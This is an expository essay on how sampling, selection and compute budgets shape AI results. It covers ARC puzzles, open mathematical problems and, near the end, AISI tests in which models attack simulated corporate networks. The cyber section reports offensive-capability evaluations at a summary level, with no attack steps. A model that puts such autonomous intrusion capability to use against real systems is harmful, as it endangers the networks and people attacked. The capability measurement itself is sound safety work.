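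They explain why by looking at pairs made up of one correct and one wrong answer. Let q be the chance that the model scores the wrong answer at least as high as the correct one. Then

q = q² + q(1 − q)

where q² is the squared bias and q(1 − q) is the variance. Averaging over more judgments makes the order of each pair settle down, which removes the variance. For some pairs, however, it settles the wrong way round, and more judging just makes the model consistently wrong about them. Buvanesh and colleagues estimate that, with enough judging, bias accounts for 91–99% of the remaining error.

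These are small models, but selection could also raise the scores of the strongest ones. On Terminal-Bench 4, a set of command-line tasks for agents, coverage with five attempts exceeds the single-attempt score by 13.0 points for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 20.9 points for Anthropic's Fable 5.1. Those gaps measure how much a perfect selector would add, not how much either model could gain by judging its own attempts.

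### Whose competence a selected answer shows

A model that both writes the answers and chooses among them deserves full credit for the result. A student who drafts five solutions and hands in the right one has shown competence at the problem, though it may have taken longer. McFadyen and colleagues' runs without feedback test this kind of competence, provided that only the last submission counts.

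When a separate verifier picks the answer, one way to divide the credit between it and the model is to estimate how much of the answer the verifier could have supplied. Picking one of 1,000 candidates provides at most about ten bits of information, equivalent to ten yes-or-no decisions. An AIME answer has only 1,000 possible values, so a perfect verifier given 1,000 different guesses can supply the entire answer. A working program of 200 tokens contains far more information, and nearly all of it has to come from the model. This is another reason to take rare successes more seriously on programs than on short numerical answers.

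Results from Cobbe and colleagues also suggest that the model that writes the answers matters more than the verifier. A large generator paired with a small verifier did much better than a small generator paired with a large verifier, and they suspect that the verifier often relied on fairly crude cues. Still, counting information can understate what a verifier contributes. If a model writes 1,000 plausible plans and can't tell which one will work, picking the right one takes only about ten yes-or-no decisions, but those may be the hardest part of the job.

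For someone deciding whether to rely on such a system, the competence belongs to the model and verifier together. Lightman and colleagues write that a system built this way is "only as reliable as the reward model [the scoring model] itself". Their 78.2% therefore measures a version of GPT-4 together with a scorer trained on about 800,000 human labels, and is little guide to how that version of GPT-4 would do alone. A verifier's record with one model also doesn't carry over to another. GPT-4o's wrong programs passed the HumanEval tests far more often than Vicuna-7B's did, so anyone who changes the model has to measure the verifier again.

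## The ARC puzzles at 1,024 samples each

In December 2024 an unreleased version of OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on the ARC coloured-grid puzzles, using 1,024 samples for each puzzle. This score, too, probably came from voting over the samples. It became one of the most disputed scores in AI, because the puzzles' designer had meant them to test how well a solver adapts to something new, and people argued about whether using that much computation defeated that purpose.

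### The puzzles

The AI researcher François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, and the same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle from ConceptARC, a simpler set in the same format, the first grid of each pair contains several coloured shapes and the second is a copy without the highest and lowest ones, so the solver should make the same change to the new grid. An answer counts only if every cell is right. A grid can have up to 900 cells in ten colours, so a model could hardly guess an answer by luck, though it might guess a three-digit number.

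Chollet designed the ARC puzzles as a fair way to compare how people and machines reason about unfamiliar problems. The puzzles rely on knowledge that people have from very early in life, such as what an object is and how to count, and he meant memorised material to be little help. In *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*, Melanie Mitchell (2024) took three assumptions from his original paper. The first two are that a solver shouldn't need much training on such puzzles and that a few demonstrations should be enough to find the rule. The third is that we might want an intelligent system to use little computation on a new task.

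### Thousands of programs from GPT-4o

GPT-4o solved 9% of the public evaluation puzzles with an ordinary prompt. Ryan Greenblatt's *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* (2024) describes how he raised that to 50% by sampling about 8,000 programs per puzzle. GPT-4o first wrote about 5,000 Python programs meant to implement the hidden rule. Greenblatt ran them on the demonstration pairs, showed GPT-4o the outputs of the 12 most promising ones, and had it write about 3,000 corrected versions. He then took a vote among the programs that got every demonstration right and submitted the top three answers.

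The demonstrations served as a verifier, much like the example tests that AlphaCode used. The demonstrations are part of the puzzle, so this method had no help that a human solver lacks.

Each doubling of the number of samples added about three percentage points. Better prompts and the correction step greatly reduced the number of samples needed. Greenblatt estimated that without corrections, his best prompt would have needed 100,000 programs per puzzle to reach 50%, and his first prompt 1.5 million. (He used only 100 puzzles, so the 50% has a standard error of five points.) Jeremy Berman later used far fewer programs, at most 500 per puzzle, and scored 53.6% on a different set, according to ARC Prize, which runs contests on the puzzles. He had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 14% on its own, repeatedly vary the programs that worked best.

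Greenblatt argued that this wasn't brute force, because 6,000 random Python programs would solve practically nothing. GPT-4o must already have been writing programs close to the right one. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) estimated that beating the benchmark by brute force would take over 100 million programs per puzzle, but noted that brute force without any AI can solve at least half of ARC. A score of 50% is therefore weak evidence of reasoning unless we know how many candidates the system tried.

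### The o3 result

ARC Prize tested the o3 preview on 100 puzzles it keeps off the internet, using two sample sizes OpenAI chose. The scores and token counts below come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), and the first cost estimates come from Mitchell's article.

| | 6 samples | 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Tokens per puzzle | 335,000 | 57 million |
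| Cost per puzzle, first estimate (December 2024) | $20 | several thousand dollars |
| Cost per puzzle at o1-pro's price (March 2025) | about $200 | about $34,000 |
| Cost per puzzle at o3-pro's price (December 2025) | $27 | $4,560 |

OpenAI had not set a price for the preview, so ARC Prize used other models' prices and changed them twice. The o1-pro row uses an assumed price of about $600 per million tokens, inferred from a line in ARC Prize's results that still seems to use the old price.

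o3 used about 56,000 tokens per sample in both settings, so the 172-fold increase in computation went into more samples rather than longer reasoning. The increase added 11.8 points, or about 1.6 per doubling. That is roughly half Greenblatt's rate, although o3 started from a much higher score and so had less room to improve.

OpenAI didn't explain how the system chose its answers. As Mitchell understood it, the system submitted the grid that appeared most often among the samples. If so, the 87.5% is much better evidence of competence than coverage with 1,024 samples would be, because nobody picked out a lucky grid afterwards.

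OpenAI had also trained the preview on 300 of the 400 public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had no version without this training to compare it with. The public release of o3 in April 2025 did not settle how much the training had helped, because OpenAI confirmed that it was a different version from the preview. ARC Prize measured 41% for the released o3 at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium, so the preview's scores were a poor guide to how the released model would perform.

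The result also changed how ARC Prize reports scores. In September 2024, it had argued that a single benchmark score isn't objective when a system can use a variable amount of computation, and it predicted many more charts of accuracy against test-time compute. After o3, it required every result to include a measure of efficiency, such as cost. Its public leaderboard had a $10,000 limit, which only the six-sample run met. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now shows each system's score against its cost per task. ARC Prize called cost a starting point, and the table above shows one weakness of using it. The estimated cost rose about tenfold and then fell by 87% as ARC Prize switched from one model's price to another's, even though the number of tokens stayed the same.

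### Brute force or heuristic search

Chollet called the result "a genuine breakthrough" and thought it was more than brute force applied to a benchmark. He argued that no amount of extra computation would have got GPT-4 to this level. Greenblatt's figures support this for practical purposes, since by his fitted curve, reaching 70% would take about two million samples per puzzle. But Chollet also thought the method was uneconomical. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle, while o3 cost several times as much even with six samples.

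Mitchell first wrote on Bluesky that "solving these tasks by brute-force compute defeats the original purpose." She later withdrew "brute-force", because a trained model generates each line of reasoning intelligently, and said that "heuristic search" would be more accurate. She still held that solving these puzzles shouldn't take huge amounts of computation.

The six-sample score supports Chollet better than the 1,024-sample score does. ARC Prize had written in September that a system might appear intelligent if it eventually finds the answer, "but not if it needs 100 guesses first", and 1,024 samples fail that standard. Six is close to the handful of possible solutions that ARC Prize thinks a person considers. With six samples, o3 scored 75.7%, above the 64% that people averaged on the somewhat easier public evaluation set. But a large ensemble of low-compute contest programs had by then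 reached 81% on another hidden set, so the first version of ARC was becoming easier to beat without any breakthrough.

Nobody outside OpenAI knew how much o3 searched within a single sample. Chollet guessed that it explored many chains of reasoning and used a second model to rate them, somewhat as AlphaZero explores moves. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI thought it could be just one language model writing from beginning to end. If Lambert was right, the only search was the sampling and the vote.

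Mitchell cared more about whether o3 had found rules that would generalise. She gave the example of a network that played the video game *Breakout* very well but did dramatically worse when researchers moved the paddle up a few pixels. A program could likewise solve an ARC puzzle with a rule that happens to fit and then fail on a slight variation of the puzzle.

### Right grids from unintended rules

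In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), Beger, Yi, Mitchell and colleagues tested this on the released o3 and two other models. They gave each model one attempt at each of 480 ConceptARC puzzles, which cover 16 simple ideas such as "inside and outside". The models had to give the rule as well as the new grid. The researchers then judged whether each rule was the intended one, an unintended one that still fitted the demonstrations, or wrong.

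On the puzzle about the highest and lowest shapes, Claude Sonnet 4 gave the intended rule. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by the number that stood for each colour, and removing the first two. That rule fits all the demonstrations, but the colour numbers are arbitrary, and it produced the wrong grid. *Investigating Abstraction Capabilities of the o3 Model Using Textual and Visual Modalities*, an earlier poster by Beger, Fu and colleagues, shows o3 getting the right grid on a puzzle of this kind by deleting every shape that touched the edge, although that rule didn't fit two of the demonstrations.

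These are the results when the models received the grids as text and could run Python code:

| Solver | Correct grids | Share of correct grids with an unintended or wrong rule |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | about 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | about 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | about 19% |
| People | 73.0% | about 7% |

By this count, o3 combined a correct grid with the intended rule on at most 55% of all puzzles. For people the figure is between 54% and 68%, because the researchers couldn't classify about 19% of the rules that people gave with correct grids. If those rules matched the intended ones as often as the rest did, the figure would be about 67%. People also saw the grids as pictures, and nobody has checked whether they would use number tricks if they had to work from text.

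A model may not have used the rule it stated, but its grid matched that rule in over 90% of the cases the researchers examined. The result on a single puzzle is less dependable than the overall rates. When each model tried 48 of the puzzles three times, the rates stayed stable, but a model's rule fell into the same category all three times on only about 55% of the puzzles.

When o3 worked without Python, raising its reasoning effort from low to medium increased its accuracy on text from 68.3% to 77.1%, and it also gave correct rules more often. At least over that range, some of the gain came from better understanding of the puzzles. The study didn't test high effort or anything like 1,024 samples.

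Accuracy can also understate how often a model finds the intended rule. Given the puzzles as images and access to Python, o3 produced the right grid on 29.2% of them but gave the intended rule on 40.0%.

Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, tested newer open-weight models on 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each, so that a rule that worked only by coincidence would probably fail on at least one. The most accurate model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the test grids right, but every model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. The highest rate was still far above the about 1% expected if a model had an independent 63.5% chance of getting each grid right. So the models often had a rule that worked on all ten grids, but on many other puzzles they had something that worked on only some of them.

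Mondorf and colleagues also found that the models' internal representations of the puzzles clustered by the operation applied to the objects, such as moving or recolouring them, rather than by ideas like "inside and outside". The models form abstractions that carry over between puzzles, though not mainly the ones the puzzles' designers intended.

### Harder puzzles and cheaper answers

ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, has the same format but harder puzzles. Chollet had predicted that o3 might score under 30% on it even with high compute, while a smart person would get over 95% without training. The released o3 scored about 3%. Whatever o3 had learned from the first set didn't carry over to harder puzzles of the same kind, which supports Mitchell's doubts.

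A program with no neural network did better than that on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Case and Danger report a score of 13.3% in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, using a search that took 30 seconds of processor time and cost $0.000035 per puzzle. They had built in pattern-matchers for the basic knowledge that ARC assumes. As with Deep Blue, the right built-in knowledge made a simple search effective.

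Scores on ARC-AGI-2 started low but have since risen. According to ARC Prize, the best contest entry of 2025 got 24% at $0.20 per puzzle. Its technical report, *ARC Prize 2025*, describes an entry that used synthetic data heavily and built on a system that trained further during the test. Neither fits the assumption that a solver should need little training. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed 85% in the 2026 contest, which Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%. The leaderboard lists the budget for contest entries as $50 for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each. General-purpose models have scored higher, with ARC Prize's *Results* listing GPT-5.6 at 92.5% in July 2026 and GPT-6.2 at 95.8% in November.

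Costs on the first version fell just as fast. Chollet had expected cost-performance to improve "quite dramatically" within months or years, and Greenblatt had written that an approach costing ten times as much as human labour would probably cost far less in a few years. Both were right. In December 2025 ARC Prize found that GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% at $11.64 per puzzle, about 1/390 of what the o3 preview had cost to score 87.5%. That was still more than twice what ARC Prize had paid people. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* reports that a system from Poetiq solves over 40% for less than a cent per puzzle.

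Greenblatt's most detailed forecast is harder to score because nobody is known to have tried exactly what it describes. He gave a 70% chance that three top engineers with a year, $10 million of computing and permission to retrain GPT-4o could beat typical online workers for under $100 per puzzle. He guessed that those workers solve about 70% of the puzzles, and the o3 preview passed that score within the year, at about $27 per puzzle.

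On the first set, then, the 1,024-sample score was a good forecast of what would soon be affordable. ARC-AGI-2 is a warning against treating a low score as a forecast of what models will remain unable to do. Models solved over 90% of its puzzles within about 15 months of a 3% score. AlphaCode's failures were similarly no guide to how soon models would solve harder contest problems.

### Games without instructions

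ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with simple games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and a list of legal actions, and has to discover the rules and the goal. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the score compares the player's number of actions with that of people seeing the game for the first time. A score of 100% means completing every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline. Trying moves at random therefore lowers the score, but a model can compute for any length of time between moves.

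The best verified score was 0.51% at launch and rose to 7.78% in early July with GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 got 30.2% later that month, GPT-6 Astra 99.9% in September, and GPT-6.2 100% in November.

Much of that rise came from the scaffold, the software around the model. ARC Prize's standard version keeps only the notes that a model chooses to write down, while a second version uses the developer's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and to condense long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) credits these features with tripling GPT-5.6's score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results for the whole test:

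| Reasoning effort | Score, standard scaffold | Score, developer's scaffold | Approximate cost, standard scaffold | Approximate cost, developer's scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

Here the more expensive runs mostly scored lower. A model that plans badly or keeps losing track of what it has learned probably needs more moves, and each move adds to the cost. Scores also still differ between scaffolds. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard scaffold, behind Claude Fable 5.2 at 81.2%.

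Zeng and colleagues raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 95.4% without changing the model. Their scaffold has the model write a game's rules as a program, check the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan. They also reran any game that scored below 80 and kept the better result, so a small part of the selection relied on the grader's scores.

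ARC Prize had expected even an AI that finished the games to need many more actions than a person. That prediction failed within six months. At maximum effort with the developer's scaffold, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It may have computed far more between moves than a person does, but it learned the games from less experience, which is very hard to explain as trial and error.

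Mitchell's question about generalisation still has only a partial answer. The best models now do well on hidden tasks in two different formats. But each time, the developers had public examples and good reasons to improve on that test. The detailed studies of rules covered 2025 models and open-weight ones. Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas. Scores from models finished before their developers saw ARC-AGI-4 would be better evidence on Mitchell's question than slightly higher scores on the older sets.

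## Open mathematical problems where one success is enough

Open mathematical problems have no known answers, unlike the puzzles ARC Prize sets. Mathematicians can still check a new proof, and one correct proof is enough. The proof checker Lean accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the axioms, and an accepted proof establishes the theorem however many earlier attempts failed.

Google DeepMind's FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2023, was an early system built on this idea. One of its targets was the cap set problem in eight dimensions. The goal is to choose as many points as possible, each with eight coordinates of 0, 1 or 2, without choosing three on a line (lines wrap around from 2 to 0). FunSearch built each set by adding points one at a time, and a short program decided the order. Given some of the better programs so far, a language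 model wrote a new one. The system ran it, scored it by the size of the resulting set and kept it if it worked. High-scoring programs were more likely to be used as examples in the next round. After about a million programs, FunSearch had a set of 512 points, while the previous record was 496.

FunSearch needed a score that went up as its programs improved. Most open problems require a proof, and a half-finished proof has no obvious score, so a system has to search for a proof without that feedback.

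### The unit-distance problem

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had settled a question Paul Erdős asked in 1946: given n points in a plane, how many pairs can be exactly distance 1 apart?

A row of evenly spaced points gives n − 1 pairs. A square grid gives about 2n, because each point has four neighbours at distance 1 and every pair uses two points. Erdős did better by rescaling the grid. In a grid with spacing 1, a point has 16 others at distance √65, since 65 equals both 1 + 64 and 16 + 49. If the grid shrinks until √65 becomes 1, it has about 8n pairs. Larger grids contain distances that occur even more often, which leads to

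n^(1 + C/log log n)

pairs, where C is a constant. The extra part of the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, and most experts believed him.

The model proved him wrong by showing, for infinitely many values of n, how to arrange the n points so that at least n^(1 + δ) pairs are at distance 1, where δ is a fixed positive number. The proof gave no value for δ, but Will Sawin of Princeton later showed that 0.014 works.

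*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) explains how the new construction differs from Erdős's. The points of a square grid correspond to the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. Erdős kept to that number system and used more and more primes to find distances that occur often. The model instead fixed the primes and used a sequence of increasingly complicated number systems. Sawin, one of the nine mathematicians who wrote the commentary, explains why people were likely to miss this. The most natural generalisation is to pick one of these other systems and let the grid grow, but this gives Erdős's bound again whichever system one picks, so nothing suggests that changing the system would help.

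According to OpenAI, this was a general-purpose model with no special training for mathematics and no scaffold for searching through proof strategies. The company was testing it on a collection of Erdős problems. Alon and colleagues report that the model generated the mathematics "in one shot", and that people then improved the presentation with OpenAI's Codex. That one attempt still involved a lot of search. Arul Shankar, another of the nine, read the model's written reasoning and saw it run quickly through a vast array of ideas, mostly looking for a counterexample, then work through the proof methodically once it reached the crucial idea.

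*On LLM Math Capabilities* (Rybin, 2026) estimated the cost of the attempt. OpenAI had released about 120 pages of summarised reasoning, and Rybin assumed that the full text was 20 times as long, or at most two million tokens. Two million tokens would cost $100 at $50 per million, or $540 at the price of GPT-5.5-Pro. Neither figure includes failed attempts on this problem or others.

### What the success curve adds

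Models with very different abilities can each produce one published proof. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving each of 100 open problems. It has a 63% chance of solving at least one, and its developer can then announce a proof. Another model might solve that same problem every time and never solve the other 99. The announcements would look the same, but rerunning each model on the solved problem would soon distinguish them.

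After checking the proof, OpenAI's researchers reran the unit-distance problem with different amounts of test-time compute and published their models' success rates as a curve. METR cites it as an example of a curve that shows the probability of solving a single task. A benchmark's curve can rise smoothly just because its tasks differ in difficulty, but that can't happen with one problem.

Repeated tries alone could still make such a curve rise, so its steepness matters. In an invented example, a $50 attempt succeeds 10% of the time, so four attempts cost $200 and produce at least one proof 34% of the time. If a single $200 attempt succeeds 60% of the time, the longer run helps the model in a way that separate tries don't. The average cost of a proof also falls, from $500 with the $50 attempts to $333 with the $200 attempts.

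Rybin compared OpenAI's curve with the one that simple repetition would produce and found that longer reasoning did better, which is evidence that the success was not just luck. However, he assumed that the extra computation was longer reasoning, while OpenAI mentions only test-time compute, which could also include several copies working in parallel. OpenAI also drew the curve for a problem it already knew its model could solve, so the curve doesn't show how likely the model is to solve the other problems in the collection.

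### Elliptic curves of high rank

The record for the highest known rank of an elliptic curve was also broken in August 2026, without any comparable new idea. An elliptic curve is given by an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b. A few solutions in whole numbers or fractions can generate others, and the curve's rank is the number of independent solutions needed to generate them all, apart from a finite number. Most elliptic curves have rank 0 or 1. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Noam Elkies found a curve of rank at least 28 in 2006, and that he and Zev Klagsbrun reached 29 in 2024. Then Levent Alpöge and Ava Howell of Anthropic, working with Claude, announced curves of rank at least 30 and 31. Bischoff's *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve* reports that Claude needed only days to beat the old record.

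The record rank is now at least 32. *Rank ≥ 32* (Elkies, Klagsbrun and Li, 2026) gives one such curve, which has a 71-digit coefficient, and lists 32 solutions. Anyone can check the solutions by substituting them into the equation, and a standard calculation confirms that they are independent.

Samuel Li, an engineer and amateur number theorist, estimates that he and others have searched about 10^19 elliptic curves. They have found three of rank at least 32. All the new record curves came from a technique Elkies pioneered in 2006, which slices a particular surface to produce curves of unusually high rank. Andrej Dujella, who keeps a history of the records, told Quanta Magazine that AI is "a real participant in the search" but that a human constructed the geometric object behind it two decades ago.

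The research group Epoch AI had set finding a rank-30 curve as a challenge for AI. Its *Elliptic Curves over ℚ of Large Rank* expressed the hope that a solution would come from "a useful new idea". This was reasonable, since the record had improved only once in 18 years, but a faster search with the old idea was enough. Lewis Combes, who helped find one of the rank-32 curves, had half-expected a new record every week, as if someone had an unpublished method for reaching any rank, but this did not happen. His collaborator Blair Butler thinks that deciding whether ranks have a limit would take a new idea.

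### Search and new methods

Both results involved search, but the unit-distance model had to determine where to look. In the rank race, people had already done that, and what remained was to check an enormous number of curves.

Tim Gowers, another of the nine mathematicians, offers a way to compare the two. He and his colleagues at Cambridge have been trying to measure how hard a proof is by the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. An expert without the hints could try every possible set instead. If the hints take k bits to write down and the expert then needs time t to finish, the difficulty is roughly

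2^k + t

A ten-bit hint picks out one of about a thousand possibilities, and a 40-bit hint picks out one of about a trillion, so trying many approaches can replace a short hint but soon becomes hopeless for a long one. Gowers adds that a surprising hint should count for more than its length. "Look for a counterexample" takes one bit, but it was worth much more when nearly everyone believed Erdős.

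Gowers thinks the unit-distance result needed a fairly short set of hints, and guesses that Guth and Katz's solution of a related problem about distances would have needed a much longer one. He first misheard the news as a proof of the conjecture and was relieved to learn it was a disproof, because he thought a computer might find a counterexample by trying lots of things and getting lucky. He doesn't claim that this is what happened. He thinks any remaining human advantage is almost certainly one of efficiency rather than kind.

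Others give the model more credit. Shankar calls its ideas original and ingenious. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the experts who wrote the commentary would have found a counterexample themselves if someone had assembled them to look for one. But that instruction already contains the most valuable hint, and she acknowledges that nobody had a reason to give it. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample using varying number systems. He considered increasingly complex systems, the step that turned out to work, but found them intimidating and made no progress. He warns that the steps of a proof always look obvious once it is complete.

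Gowers seems right that the difference is one of degree, partly because there are cases in between. Since August, Li has found several new surfaces that work about as well as Elkies's, so he has extended the old method as well as searched with it. Most ingredients of the model's construction also came from earlier work, according to Alon and colleagues, and Sawin found serious obstacles to extending it to two closely related problems. The difference still matters for forecasting. A bigger search with a known method should yield more results of the same type until the method stops producing them, whereas a system that can choose its own methods could succeed on problems where no search is under way.

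In May, Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths* argued that the unit-distance result was not a radical break from earlier progress. Gowers bet that AI would soon solve many problems that nobody could dismiss as easier than they had looked, and he was right. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) recounts that dozens of open problems were solved in the following months, and that on November 20 Alpöge, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The day before, Quanta had published its article on the rank race under a headline about AI's current limits.

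### What a checked proof settles

A checked proof settles whether the theorem is true. Mathematicians checked the proof of the unit-distance result, and *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a 14,831-line Lean version. That version assumes two previously published theorems, whose statements its authors compared by hand with the original sources. Unlike a trained scoring model, Lean does not accept a wrong proof because it looks plausible, but someone still has to check that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended.

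But a valid proof may not be new. In 2025 an OpenAI vice president announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years*, the model had found existing solutions in the literature. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, explained that "open" on the site meant only that he didn't know of a solution.

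Even a valid, new proof doesn't show how often the system can produce one. Judging that requires knowing how many problems it tried, how often it failed and what all the attempts cost. Daniel Litt, another commentator, observes that the best autonomous AI mathematics has come from going through whole lists of problems and solving some of them. Wood complains that a single result hides all the times AI has claimed a proof and been wrong.

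Even a large number of successes doesn't tell us the success rate unless we know how many problems were tried. In October 2026 OpenAI released 372 results on open problems from an unreleased model, almost all of them from one agent given one prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). The success rate would be very different if the model had tried 500 problems than if it had tried 50,000. For an earlier set of ten results from August, theHigherGeometer (2026), an account on the social network Mathstodon, passed on an unconfirmed rumour that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems.

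### Counting the failures

*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, is the most careful test so far. Bloom picked 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026, based on their interest and apparent difficulty. Each model got one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, and had to produce a proof or disproof that Lean would accept. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two, at about $10,000 per success. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 resolved none.

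The budget affected even this small score. Because OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, the attempts could run to about $550 before the software stopped them. Astra disproved a third conjecture at a cost of $405, which Adamczewski and Bloom left out of the score. They then made further attempts, many with larger budgets, and Astra resolved five conjectures in all:

| Conjecture | Outcome | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
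|---|---|---|---|
| 1: sets of numbers whose subsets all have different sums | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74: colouring graphs that are nearly two-colourable | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126: prime factors of sums of pairs | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548: trees inside graphs with many edges | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571: how many edges a graph can have without containing a given pattern | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |
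| 56 others, each attempted two to five times | Unresolved | 0 of 172 | – |

The attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per resolved conjecture. The successes were concentrated in a few conjectures. If every attempt had had the same chance of success, the 14 successes would probably have been spread over about a dozen. Astra was reliable on conjectures 74 and 126, and Adamczewski and Bloom think that its proofs of each fall into three distinct arguments, so it wasn't just repeating one lucky idea. On two of the others it succeeded in only one of three attempts, so a single attempt could easily have missed them.

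This relates to a question Rybin raised in May. He roughly estimated that GPT-5.5-Pro solves minor open problems in 0.4% of single attempts, and asked whether it can solve only 0.4% of the problems or has a 0.4% chance of solving each one. With 250 tries per problem, it would still solve 0.4% of them in the first case but about 63% in the second. He thought it was mostly true that the model can solve only a small share of the problems. The results for Astra suggest the same, though they come from a different model and harder problems.

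A model with mathematical ability can still score low on this test, because it must also write its proof in Lean and prove any standard results that Lean's library lacks. The Lean version of the unit-distance proof assumes two theorems without proof. The test does not allow such assumptions, so a model that found the same argument might well have scored nothing within $300.

Success rates also depend heavily on the choice of problems. Adamczewski and Bloom mention an earlier study in which Tsoukalas and colleagues ran a proof-search agent on all 353 Erdős statements then in a public Lean collection. The agent resolved nine statements, or 2.5%, but these covered only seven problems, four of which were unambiguously settled. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes Erdős's problems as the source of AI's greatest mathematical successes. Rybin suspects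 that AI has done well on them mostly because they get so much attention, not because it has a special talent for combinatorics.

In October, First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, used ten problems from several other fields, all with known solutions of at most 12 pages. Thirty experts graded the answers. GPT-6 Astra solved seven for a total of $36. ProofCouncil, a scaffold built on Astra, solved nine for $1,888, so the extra computation cost about $930 per additional correct answer. The 70% here is hard to reconcile with 3% on Bloom's list unless a claim of competence specifies the type of problem. Astra is good at research problems that have a short solution, but nobody knows in advance whether an open problem has one.

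## Cyber-attack tests run at up to 100 million tokens

One success can make up for many failures when breaking into a computer network, as it can when proving a theorem, and whoever succeeds can usually tell. AISI runs models through simulated attacks to find out what an attacker could do with them. In 2026 it let some runs use up to 100 million tokens, 40 times the 2.5 million it allows when it compares models over time.

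In the smaller tests, called capture-the-flag tasks, a model has to find a hidden string of letters and numbers in a self-contained system. The easiest tasks suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest usually require a specialist with ten years' experience. The larger tests, called cyber ranges, simulate whole networks. In "The Last Ones", the model starts with access to a corporate network of about 20 machines and has to complete 32 steps to reach protected data. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours.

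### Higher scores at larger budgets

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, describes tests that AISI ran with Irregular, an AI security company. AISI raised the limit on its short tasks to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular let models take 1,000 turns on its own tasks. Both found that success rates kept rising, and that models released from November 2025 onwards gained more than older ones. On AISI's tasks, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when the budget was raised from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

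With a limit of 50 million tokens, a run cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. In AISI's plot, the cost per success fell at first as the token budget grew, because very small budgets produce hardly any successes. It then rose, because the extra tokens went to runs that had already gone wrong.

A security score means little without the rules used to calculate it. *CT0* (2026), a paper on a security model, points out that OpenAI's reports give capture-the-flag results as pass@12, the chance that at least one of 12 attempts succeeds, estimated from 16 runs. A model with a 10% chance of solving each task per attempt would score 72% on that measure. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored a similar 73% on the expert-level tasks in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, but that figure is an average over single attempts, so it reflects far more reliable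 performance.

### Finishing "The Last Ones"

No model finished "The Last Ones" with a budget below 30 million tokens. Mythos Preview was the first to finish it, in April 2026. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, which never finished. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May, adds results for GPT-5.5 and a newer version of Mythos Preview. In July, Kimi K3, a Chinese model later released for public download, finished the range once, according to TechInformed.

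| Model | Reported in | Runs that finished "The Last Ones" | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 | AISI |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | AISI |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | AISI |
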